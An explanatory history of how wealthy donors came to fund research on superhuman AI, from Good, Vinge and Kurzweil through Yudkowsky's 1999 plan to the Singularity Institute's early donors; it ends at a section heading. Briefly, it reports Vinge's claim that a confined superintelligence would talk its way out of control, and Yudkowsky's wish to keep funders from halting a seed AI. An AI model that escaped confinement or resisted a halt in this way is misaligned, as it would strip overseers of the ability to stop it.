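# Private money for the singularity: how wealthy individuals came to fund research on superhuman AI

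## What is the singularity, and what does funding research on it mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which smarter-than-human intelligence comes into being. That intelligence would then drive further change, and people could no longer predict the future. Most versions of the idea involve artificial intelligence (AI). Since the late 1990s, a small group of futurists has argued that the singularity could happen within a lifetime, that it could go very well or very badly, and that wealthy people should fund work on it. Some wealthy people agreed, and they gave to charities, founded institutes, funded prizes and bought stakes in companies. At first their money sustained a few tiny nonprofits. Later, some of it went to companies that now build the most capable AI systems in the world.

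Most writing on the subject goes back to three texts, from 1965, 1993 and 2005. Only the later two use the word "singularity", and they use it in slightly different senses.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the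 twentieth century. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978 and proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

Good did not work out whether the process would keep going once it had started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), later stated the condition in a post for the organisation (2007). Comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction, he wrote that each improvement in intelligence must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Suppose each improvement triggers *k* more. The total, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, there are two improvements in all before progress stalls, and if *k* is 0.9,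 there are ten. If *k* is 1 or above, the sum grows without bound, and only physical limits stop progress. Nobody knows the value of *k* for machine intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) conceded that the easiest improvements tend to come first, which would lower *k*, but they still expected fast growth, partly because plenty of cheap hardware might be available by the time the software worked.

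Good also asked what the machine would be worth, since he expected it to be expensive. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to get it. On those figures, the spending would break even if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the machine. But Good added that the machine's value might be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. If the result could be a catastrophe, raising the stakes does not make the case for funding it any stronger. By 1970 Good wanted someone to start an association to consider the implications and the safeguards, according to lukeprog's (2012) timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

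The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). John von Neumann had used it in the 1950s, apparently to mean ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that what follows is unknowable. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals.

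Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Locking it up would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. Built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than a competitor's unrestricted one. When questioned in a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to exceed human biological limits), Vinge defended a much more modest position. He said that superhuman intelligence looked plausible within a few years of further progress, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. The economist Robin Hanson had tried to organise the debate around Vinge's version of the idea because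 everyone else's differed, but he gave up after this reply.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* quotes reviews from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Kurzweil described the singularity as a period rather than a point, driven by exponential growth in technology generally. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In his view, people would merge with their machines instead of losing to them. He also called anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life a "singularitarian". Activists usually use the word more narrowly, for someone who wants to bring the singularity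 about deliberately and for the good of all.

Unlike the other two, Kurzweil calculated a date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new hardware adds 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second, and each year's new hardware has a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity and dates it to 2045. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, since matching human capacity in the 2030s would presumably be disruptive enough. The date also depends on software keeping pace. Kurzweil argues that it will because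 brain science is improving exponentially, but he doesn't measure how much improvement is needed.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people mix these views together. The mild forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends Kurzweil's smooth curves to 2099 is predicting what Vinge said nobody could predict, and is assuming that progress will stay on a curve that Good's intelligence explosion would break.

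The choice among them matters to a donor. If the curves hold, the machines will arrive roughly on schedule regardless of donations, and a gift can mostly help people prepare. If the obstacle is instead a missing insight in software, as Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected, a small team with a modest budget might set off the explosion or find out in time how to make it safe. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a later analysis from Forethought, separates an explosion that runs on software alone from ones that also need AI to improve chip technology, or chip production as well. The last type requires building factories, which is beyond the means of a small charity. Vinge believed that nobody could prevent the event but that people could influence its starting conditions. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," he wrote, though he admitted that it might not be clear which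 way to push.

### What the money pays for

"Singularity research" has covered four kinds of work, and they have little in common beyond the subject.

One kind of research tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Ben Goertzel (2010) estimated the cost of a project to do this. He budgeted for 33 people at about $130,000 a year each, plus hardware and an office, and rounded the total up to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought $10 million might be enough if the project were based outside the United States and used more local staff. The money would pay for an "AGI toddler", with more to follow.

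A donor can also pay to make such a system safe. The Singularity Institute's goal was what it called "Friendly AI", an AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it rewrites its own code. Other donations fund forecasting and theoretical work on when superhuman AI might arrive, how fast it might improve and what could go wrong. The remaining use is promotion, through conferences, books and courses that spread the idea and attract recruits and more donors.

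Donors often did not distinguish between these four uses, and the organisations gave them little reason to. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Singularity Institute's work as research, education and conferences, and listed its annual Singularity Summits alongside Friendly AI and models of AI risk. An unrestricted donation to the Institute therefore paid for three of the four uses, and the staff chose how to divide it.

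The people doing the work saw sharper differences. An anonymous reader of Goertzel's post was "actually quite glad" that he lacked funding, because nobody had solved the safety problem and his project would only bring the end closer. Goertzel answered that trying to solve it by theory, without building and testing AGI systems, seemed "pretty fanciful". A donor who gave to both Goertzel and the theorists as contributions to "the singularity" was therefore funding one project that the reader thought harmful and another that Goertzel thought unlikely to work.

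It is also unclear how much money could speed up the building of superhuman AI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises answers that Baum and colleagues collected from 21 attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI. The median respondent gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040. The respondents were enthusiasts with good reason to say that money would help, yet their dates moved by only a few years when they were asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding. However, the sample was tiny, and because of a typo some respondents read the figure as $1 billion.

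### How donors hold and move the money

Most of the donors and organisations in this history are American, and US tax law shapes how they give. A public charity is a tax-exempt organisation that must draw a set share of its support from many donors, so small gifts are valuable to a charity with one very rich backer. A private foundation gets its money mainly from one person, family or company, who usually controls the board. In exchange, it must pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year and publish a list of its grants.

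Donors who want less paperwork or less publicity can use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor puts in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction straight away, and recommends grants later. The charity legally owns the money but nearly always follows the donor's recommendations. There is no general deadline for paying the money out, and outsiders often cannot tell whose account a grant came from.

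A limited liability company, which is not a charity, lets its owner make grants, buy shares and pay for political campaigns from a single office, with little public disclosure. However, putting money into the company earns no charitable deduction until the company gives it to a charity.

Matching and regranting can be combined with any of these arrangements. In a matching grant, a donor promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a limit, so a dollar-for-dollar match of $100,000 turns $100,000 of small gifts into $200,000. Whether this produces new money depends on what the donor would have done with any unmatched remainder. If the charity would have received it anyway, the match was mostly advertising. In regranting, a donor gives another person or organization a budget to hand out, which helps when the regranter knows the field better than the donor does. It also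 shifts the judgement, and the biases that come with it, to the regranter.

### Gifts and investments

A donation and an investment differ in who owns the result and who may profit from it. A donor to a charity owns no part of what the money produces. The charity owns it and must use it for its charitable purpose. The charity can pay its staff, but it cannot distribute a surplus to its founders or donors. An investor in a company gets a share of it, a claim on its profits and often a vote. If the company builds a very valuable machine, the investor gets richer, and so has a reason to want the machine built and sold.

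The line between donating and investing was blurry in this field early on. Goertzel wrote of persuading "a potential donor or investor" as though either would do. Shane Legg, before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed something in between. In a 2009 passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *2009 shane legg funding safe agi*, he criticised the Singularity Institute for betting on a single, tightly constrained design. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, though he did not specify in the passage who would own the resulting AGI. The organisation would back several promising AGI teams, drop those that stalled and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the effort would turn to making its design as safe as possible.

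### Why it had to be private money

Public agencies funded a great deal of ordinary AI research in these decades, on problems such as speech and vision. The evidence that they largely avoided superhuman AI before about 2015 is circumstantial. Goertzel's account is the most direct, though he was hardly neutral because he was asking for money. He wrote that he had spoken with a number of people who could afford to fund his project, and that many were interested but not confident enough to pay. When such a person consults the AI expert at the local university, he wrote, the expert will probably answer that human-level AI is centuries off. Public science agencies rely on the same kind of expert to review grant applications, so it seems likely that a proposal like his would have fared no better with them.

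Kurzweil made a related complaint about "scientist's pessimism", the habit of judging a distant goal by the difficulties of this year's work. His example was the biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. Governments paid for much of that project anyway, so expert scepticism doesn't always keep public money away. But the genome project had the support of many scientists, while superhuman AI had very little.

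The subject did receive a little public support. NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored the symposium for which Vinge wrote his essay, and graduate students at Xiamen University in China were applying Goertzel's software to robots. Commercial funding could divert work from AGI. Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented perhaps 40 percent of its design by 2010, but beyond the core infrastructure it had largely chosen the parts that suited his company's application projects rather than those most needed for AGI.

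He called the remaining difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem because funders wanted an impressive demonstration first, and the demonstration needed funding. Good had foreseen this in 1965, when he wrote that even a millikeynes might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine". A rich individual doesn't need a review panel's approval and can pay before there is a demonstration.

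## Who first proposed spending private fortunes on the singularity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to have written the first detailed plan for spending private fortunes on the singularity. He wrote it in 1999 and 2000, starting before any organisation existed to receive the money. I. J. Good had estimated the cost of an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, but he doubted that anyone would pay that much. By the time Yudkowsky sought donors, one computer millionaire had already spent some of his own money on AI, and another had funded work on a different technology that futurists cared about.

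### Fredkin's prizes and Kapor's gift

Edward Fredkin learned to program while serving in the US Air Force in the 1950s. He then founded Information International Incorporated, which built machines to read data from film. Stephen Wolfram recounts in the biographical essay *Programmer of the Universe* that the company went public in January 1969 and left Fredkin worth more than $10 million on paper, or over $80 million in recent dollars. Fredkin bought an island in the Caribbean, where he expected to escape the fallout from a nuclear war. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology made him a full professor although he had no degree.

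In 1980 Fredkin, through his Fredkin Foundation, offered $100,000 for the first computer to beat a world chess champion. Teams won $5,000 in 1981 and $10,000 in 1988 for progress towards that goal, and IBM's Deep Blue team won the $100,000 in 1997. He also offered a Leibniz Prize for the proof of a "substantial" theorem in which a computer played a major role. A few teams won smaller awards for milestones, but nobody claimed the main prize, which lapsed as the foundation's assets shrank.

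A prize costs the donor very little until somebody succeeds, and the donor doesn't have to judge beforehand which team deserves support. But competitors must find the money for the work somewhere else. IBM could fund its own work, and $100,000 can't have made much difference to it. A researcher with an unusual idea and no employer would have got nothing from Fredkin's prizes until the idea had worked.

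Fredkin expected far more from AI than chess. In the 1970s he told the writer Pamela McCorduck that once machines started to get smart, they would do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, he said, the AI laboratory there might suddenly have immense power. He also worried that hardware would become so cheap that a lone genius could build such a machine in private. He wanted people to develop AI in whatever way seemed best for society as a whole, but his colleagues told him to wait until the danger was more obvious.

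Those fears would be a good reason to set up a shared international laboratory, and by 1984 Fredkin was promoting something similar. He proposed a meeting of Western and Eastern bloc researchers in Bratislava, then in Czechoslovakia, with an international AI research centre among the topics. But the reason he gave was diplomatic. Western researchers would attend in return for a Soviet concession, such as letting a computer scientist emigrate. He did not offer to pay for the centre.

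The Foresight Institute came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it was a charity with a futurist mission and a rich backer. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machines that build things atom by atom. In 1991 Mitch Kapor, who had made his fortune from the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, paid for two sister organisations, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology. Unlike Fredkin's prizes, Kapor's money went to people before they had a product or any prospect of one.

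### A mailing list for millionaires

Yudkowsky began with an email list, which he announced to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He wrote that people kept complaining that the Extropians' own list had too many poor posts and too little discussion of what to do now, and that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything.

The new list was for Singularitarians who wanted to get there as fast as possible. Yudkowsky wanted it to attract "Internet tycoons" as well as science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He would approve each member himself, and said openly that his standards would depend on supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of intelligence but not much money, so applicants with nothing scarce to offer would face the strictest tests of intelligence and manners, while he would admit "any random millionaire who thinks s/he 'might' be interested".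 He hoped the enthusiasts would learn some practical sense from the tycoons and pass on some of their dedication.

With a few narrow exceptions, he ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether any given future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to argue about those could go back to the Extropians. This was a sensible way to keep a mailing list on topic, but it meant that a millionaire who joined would hear how to bring about the singularity from members who weren't supposed to argue about whether it was a good idea.

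At this stage Yudkowsky was still thinking partly about business. One of the first posts he promised was on the commercial potential of Elisson, his design for an AI. Then, in the early hours of 28 April, he wrote in a note to himself that he might be able to map out the whole path to the singularity, and he decided to write it up.

### What each sum would buy

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) is a book-length document that describes how to get from the world of 2000 to a working "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky was 19 when he began it. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to sketch a complete path before.

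His plan relied on the software industry. Volunteers would build a new programming language, Flare, and a general framework for AI programs, Aicore, as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. Companies would adopt both because they made programming cheaper, and he noted that information technology already accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. Their profits would attract more programmers, whose improvements would go back into the project. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and, at the end, for the seed AI and the supercomputer time to run it.

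Yudkowsky sketched what the Institute could do at each level of funding.

| Money available | What Yudkowsky expected it to buy |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | The legal work to set up a nonprofit that could accept donations and apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with a full-time developer on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Full-time development teams, paid writers, conventions, a central office and at least one person to recruit volunteers and corporate users |
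| About $100 million to $1 billion, or more | The seed AI, research in cognitive science, publicity on a large scale, and possibly a supercomputer in the basement |

He thought the project would need about $100,000 to get started, with $300,000 in reserve so that it could survive for three years. At the top level, the Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He warned that all these figures were guesses, "even with respect to the order of magnitude", because he had found it very hard to learn online what it cost to run a nonprofit. He measured the second level against Foresight, which had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999.

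Elsewhere in the plan, he wrote that an institute with a couple of dozen people could probably reach the singularity, given unlimited time. The $100 million or more that the table lists for the singularity was meant to get there faster. He wanted the seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so the case for a fortune rather than a modest grant depended on whether that deadline was real.

### Who should pay, and who should decide

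Yudkowsky did not expect small donors to cover much of this. Even charities that ask the public for small gifts, he wrote, typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large donors. Foundations were a better prospect at the start, but they usually tie a grant to a particular project, which may not be the most important one. If nobody would pay for general AI, he was prepared as a last resort to build a program that taught children mathematics. He thought this was the kind of project many more foundations could fund, though it would also divert scarce talent.

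A rich individual could give money and let the Institute decide how to use it. The main strategy was therefore to find at least one donor so wealthy that money would stop being a worry. In the longer run he wanted the Institute to become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire". He couldn't phone these people, since most had a policy of not taking such calls. They would have to read about the singularity somewhere and get in touch themselves, so he planned to write for the publications they read. He reckoned it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful recruit.

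He also considered venture capital but rejected it. A start-up had a 90 percent chance of failing, he wrote, and even a successful one would take too long. By the time it had gone public and could begin on the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". An investor would also probably insist on keeping the code secret, which would give the project ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. He thought that would be a net loss. The biggest problem was that he was trying to "bring about the end of the human condition", with profit as a pleasant side effect, and he doubted that any investor would accept that aim, whatever the expected return.

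Yudkowsky had nothing against getting rich along the way. He imagined a company called Crimson Headgear Inc. (a joke about Red Hat, which sold support for the free operating system Linux) that would sell support for Flare and make some Singularitarians wealthy. As an example of what might happen, he cited the programmer Eric Raymond, who woke up one morning to find that his 0.3 percent of another Linux company, then valued at $12 billion, was worth $36 million. Yudkowsky called such valuations "loony" and doubted that they would last five years.

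Yudkowsky also saw a danger in donors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the engineers tell the board of directors that the seed AI is almost ready to run. The board consists of funders who "thought the Singularity sounded cool" but never got used to the idea emotionally, and they lose their nerve. They might insist on built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable. Or they might stop AI research altogether and switch to uploading, the copying of human minds into computers.

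He answered the question of who should decide how to program the AI with "Well, me, of course", then said more generally that it should be whoever knows most about the seed AI. He didn't trust a board, a vote among Singularitarians, or even a referendum of the whole planet with the decision. He thought these were engineering questions, and that making them political would only invite more people to interfere.

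His safeguard was to make it easy to leave. The code would be public, staff contracts would let people quit together without penalty, and the Institute would publish its accounts, including everyone's salary, so that a breakaway group could copy how it worked. If the board interfered too much, the engineers could take the code and start again elsewhere. But he admitted that they would still need at least one major funder to back them.

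The safeguard did not last long. In a note he added after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that much of the plan was obsolete and that the Institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source. Engineers who walked out might then have had to leave the code behind. Whether that matters depends on who would have been right in the nightmare scenario. Yudkowsky assumed that the board would be wrong to hesitate, but if the seed AI were dangerous, a board able to stop it might be the last protection against it.

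### A billion dollars in five years

A year to the day after announcing the mailing list, Yudkowsky tried the argument on a wider audience. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had asked how to use up a billion dollars within five years while doing as much good as possible. The science-fiction writer David Brin had asked a similar question about daring projects for the new century. Kelly got the idea from a manager who told him it is surprisingly hard to give away a billion dollars. If a donor gives away less than 10 percent a year, the remainder grows faster than they can spend it. To use up the money in five years, they would have to spend at least $200 million a year, about 500 times what Foresight spent in 1997.

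Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, replied that the key to effectiveness was originality. He argued that a gift of $10 million to a popular cause adds a small push to a vast network of forces that mostly cancel one another out. In his example of famine relief, a dictatorship that caused the famine can also confiscate the food parcels, and the gift leaves it in power. To have a large effect, a donor has to push in a new direction or change the network itself. Working with information instead of physical goods also helps, because handing out food to a billion people might take a million helpers, but one laboratory team can invent something that a billion people use.

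He then tried to explain why rich people rarely gave this way. They are surrounded by people who want their money, so they mostly talk to friends and other rich people, and a stranger with a brilliant idea can't reach them. Committees make it worse, because members risk their careers only when they say yes, and a single no is enough to kill an idea. He thought evolution was partly responsible too. A young female monkey named Imo worked out how to wash potatoes, and within a few years most of the monkeys on her island were doing it. Since the others benefited as much as she did, natural selection favored copying and gave inventors no extra advantage.

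He offered eight sample projects, some charities and some businesses. One was a set of institutes that would test students, so that colleges would have to compete on teaching. Another would show people live scans of their brains to train them to notice self-deception. He also proposed a fund through which anyone could invest five dollars in start-ups, and a political committee that would try to unseat members of Congress who obstructed Silicon Valley.

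If someone gave him $10 million, he wrote, all of these would have to wait, because AI came first. With a billion, he would spend as much as possible on AI, then as much as possible on the Singularity Institute and the rest of the plan. He expected to have money left over even then and could think of thirty or forty other projects to seed with it, but finding people to run them would still be a problem.

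He finally asked donors for much less. For every $100 million that Silicon Valley's philanthropists spent on ordinary giving, he wanted them to spend $10 million on unusual ideas. He called this "technophilanthropy", or charity for technophiles. A donor following this rule with a billion dollars to give away would set aside about $91 million for unusual ideas of every kind, slightly less than the plan's top level of funding for AI alone. If his argument for putting AI first was sound, the rule set aside far too little. But donors who found the argument only faintly plausible could still follow the rule, and there were many more of them than donors who were convinced.

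Yudkowsky said that he was not writing to ask for money for the Singularity Institute, but he described its work, referred readers to the plan and invited philanthropists to email him. The Nasdaq stock index had peaked less than four weeks before he posted this, and over the next two years many internet fortunes disappeared. In the same post, he called the stock market, the main source of the wealth he hoped to tap, "a bubble, and we all know it".

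### Testing the argument

Together, the plan and the reply to Kelly and Brin contain an argument with four premises. A smarter-than-human mind could solve problems that people cannot, so paying for one does more good than working on the problems directly (leverage). Hardly anyone is paying for one, so one more donor makes a big difference (neglect). The mind has to be built soon, or another technology will destroy humanity first (urgency). A project that a rich person could afford has a decent chance of success (feasibility).

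In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky described a formal way to weigh such choices. For each action, the probability of each possible future is multiplied by its value, and the results are added up. The best action is the one with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to a war fought with nanotechnology and a 50 percent chance of leading to the singularity. Another action lowers these chances to 20 and 45 percent. If the singularity has value *S*, the war has value −*W* and every other future has value zero, the totals are 0.5*S* − 0.3*W* and 0.45*S* − 0.2*W*. The second action is better whenever *W* is more than half of *S*. He said that he never did the arithmetic himself and that rough sizes were enough. An action, including a donation, should be judged by how far it shifts the probabilities.

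The example does not account for an AI that turns out badly, which is the main weakness in the premise about leverage. If a smarter mind would use its abilities to benefit people, creating one might well be worth more than any other gift. But if its value were negative, as Good had warned it might be, the same leverage would multiply the harm. The Singularity Institute's focus on Friendly AI came later. In the plan, Yudkowsky counted leaving the seed AI alone among the risks that a mature person has to accept.

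In the reply to Kelly and Brin, Yudkowsky argued that the failure of a thousand children to solve a problem doesn't show that an adult will fail. That is true, but it doesn't show that the adult will succeed, and some problems are hard for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. The dictatorship that seizes food parcels in his example already knows how to feed people. A brilliant adviser would be of little use unless it could also make the dictator listen, and an AI that could do that would be more alarming to fund.

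The premise about neglect was true. An institute with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars fairly represented the whole enterprise, and it had no competitors. It is harder to tell from this whether the idea deserved money. Donors may neglect a good idea because nobody they know has mentioned it, or they may have heard of it and decided that it won't work. The closed social circles and timid committees that Yudkowsky blamed would keep money from bad ideas as well as good ones.

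Yudkowsky's own rule also posed a problem for him. He wrote to Kelly and Brin that there was no prospect of a big win if someone had already tried a thing with more money *and* more intelligence. By then, governments had been funding AI research for about four decades, and some very clever people had worked on it. In the plan, Yudkowsky argued that almost none of this work counted. He said that only one program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had been a real attempt to design a mind, and that it had done fairly well at tasks from game-playing to circuit design. He therefore saw "no long history of failure to contend with". This may be right, but it is a convenient argument, because most people who propose a new approach to an old problem could say that earlier attempts weren't really attempts at it.

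The case for the plan rested mainly on urgency, which came from Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology much more than from fear of AI. He wrote that "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race is nanotechnology". He expected governments to race to build weapons with it and then use them. He thought nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war less likely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack such limits. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the steps from the invention to the war.

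The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a related argument in 1988, which lukeprog includes in the timeline of early ideas. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines would threaten human existence, but he thought people had little choice about building them, because a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later and only a more capable culture could cope. Unlike Yudkowsky's version, this argument gave donors no particular reason to give money right away, since such dangers might be thousands of years away.

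To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no singularity came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with a midpoint of 2012, which he later moved to 2010 or earlier. By these estimates, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology unless somebody sped it up, and uploading was too far off to be worth trying.

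There was no singularity before 2020, so his condition held and the forecast can be fairly tested. The kind of nanotechnology he meant did not arrive in that period, so a donor who gave in 2000 to beat the nanotechnology deadline would have been working to a false one. AI missed his date too, but it has since come much closer than nanotechnology has.

Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology turned out wrong, but it may have been reasonable in 2000, when plenty of informed people were excited about the technology. Even if his dates had been right, his argument would have needed another estimate. If a war fought with nanotechnology and a badly made AI would be equally disastrous, hurrying AI along helps only if it is more likely to prevent the war than to result in a badly made AI. Yudkowsky estimated only one of these two likelihoods.

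The evidence for feasibility was the weakest. Flare did not yet have a finished design, and Yudkowsky cheerfully confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware", the advertising of software that doesn't exist. The first version of Aicore was, in his words, "simply an idea". He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate that success would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Donors can reliably buy only the last of these. Yudkowsky thought that his own ideas might make up for the shortage of Einsteins, but he had not yet built anything that donors could use to check this.

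His view of what the job required also changed quickly. In the original plan, he wrote that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted to create an entire industry. In the note he added after July 2000, he said a private research team could develop the seed AI in three stages, possibly with fewer resources than he had previously thought. He attributed this to a better understanding of seed AI and kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. New ideas can make a project that much easier, but a donor might reasonably have wondered how firm either estimate was.

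Yudkowsky expected $1 billion, the plan's top level of funding, to be ample for the whole effort. The leading AI companies now each spend several times that every year. The comparison is a little unfair to the original plan, which relied on volunteers and a new industry to bear much of the cost, but fairer to the revised version, in which a private team would do the work by itself.

The companies also took a different route from the one Yudkowsky expected. He wrote that creating a seed AI was "not a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and believed it would take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original programming. Today's most capable systems come largely from fairly simple learning methods, used with enormous amounts of data and hardware. A charity with a few rich donors might have been able to afford the work if it had depended mainly on brilliant programming.

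## Who paid for the Singularity Institute?

Yudkowsky's plan called for at least one donor so rich that the Singularity Institute would never have to worry about money. The Institute went more than twenty years without finding one and depended on a series of smaller donors instead. Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, founded it with Yudkowsky on 27 July 2000 and funded its early work. From 2006 it relied heavily on Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, who gave about $1.6 million in all. By January 2013, when the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it had a wider range of donors and was raising more than $1 million a year. The Atkinses had backed an attempt to build a superhuman AI, but by 2013 the staff worked mainly on how to make such an AI safe.

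### The Atkinses and the first donors

The Institute began accepting donations from the public in April 2001, once the tax authorities recognised it as a public charity. Yudkowsky announced on the Foresight Institute's website (2001) that donors could give by cheque, credit card or PayPal and deduct the gift from their taxes. He wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching a seed AI.

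The Institute made little progress towards that. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it started work on Flare, the programming language from the plan, in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. Apart from that, its main activity was Yudkowsky's own research, and until 2005 it paid him through grants. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the tax returns for 2002 to 2009, cites a statement in them that no public money went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer of the charity. If so, the money probably came from the Atkinses or others close to the Institute. At the end of 2004, the Institute had about $32,000 in hand.

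The public was not giving much. In the Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, its new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), listed the people who had donated in March and April of that year. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200 and two others $200 each, while five people gave between $10 and $150 a month. That adds up to about $9,200 over the two months, and three quarters of it came from Evans.

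Emerson also announced a matching drive, the "Challenge Grant Challenge". He wanted major donors to put up a combined $10,000, which would then match smaller gifts for 90 days. So far one person had pledged $2,000. All the money would go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, who five years earlier had estimated that he would need $100,000 to get the project started.

### Thiel's gifts

In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where far more technology investors lived. That December it opened a $100,000 matching drive funded by Thiel, ten times as large as Emerson's. Other donors had matched the full amount by the time the drive closed in February 2006. By then Thiel had also joined the Institute's board of advisers.

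Tax returns suggest that Thiel gave less to the next year's drive than the $200,000 usually credited to him, which was half of a $400,000 match. *SIAI* lists 2007 gifts of $125,000 from Thiel, $75,000 from Brian Cartmell and $123,000 from Robert Zahra. Thiel's and Cartmell's gifts add up to $200,000, so the half credited to Thiel may have come from both of them. The three donors gave $323,000 that year, which was most of the Institute's donations.

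Thiel explained his giving as a venture capitalist would. In a statement that the Institute used in a fundraising post, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), he said that the key question for an investor is where a small amount can make a big difference. He called the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy" and praised what it had done with little money. Yudkowsky had put the same premise about leverage to Kelly and Brin. Thiel acted on it, but gave much less than a billion dollars.

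Losing Thiel would have hurt the Institute. In early 2011 staff estimated that he had given $250,000 over the previous year, out of a total of $500,000 to $700,000. The total was probably higher, since the Institute's 2010 tax return shows revenue of $914,898, including $756,002 in donations. Even on those figures, Thiel supplied about a third of the donations. *SIAI* had predicted a broad base of small donors, but concedes, "I must have been out to lunch when making this prediction."

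The Institute's small reserves also left it vulnerable to unexpected losses. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts. The Institute recovered some of the money through legal action. It made Willey its chief compliance officer within weeks and its chief operating officer the following April.

### The Singularity Summit

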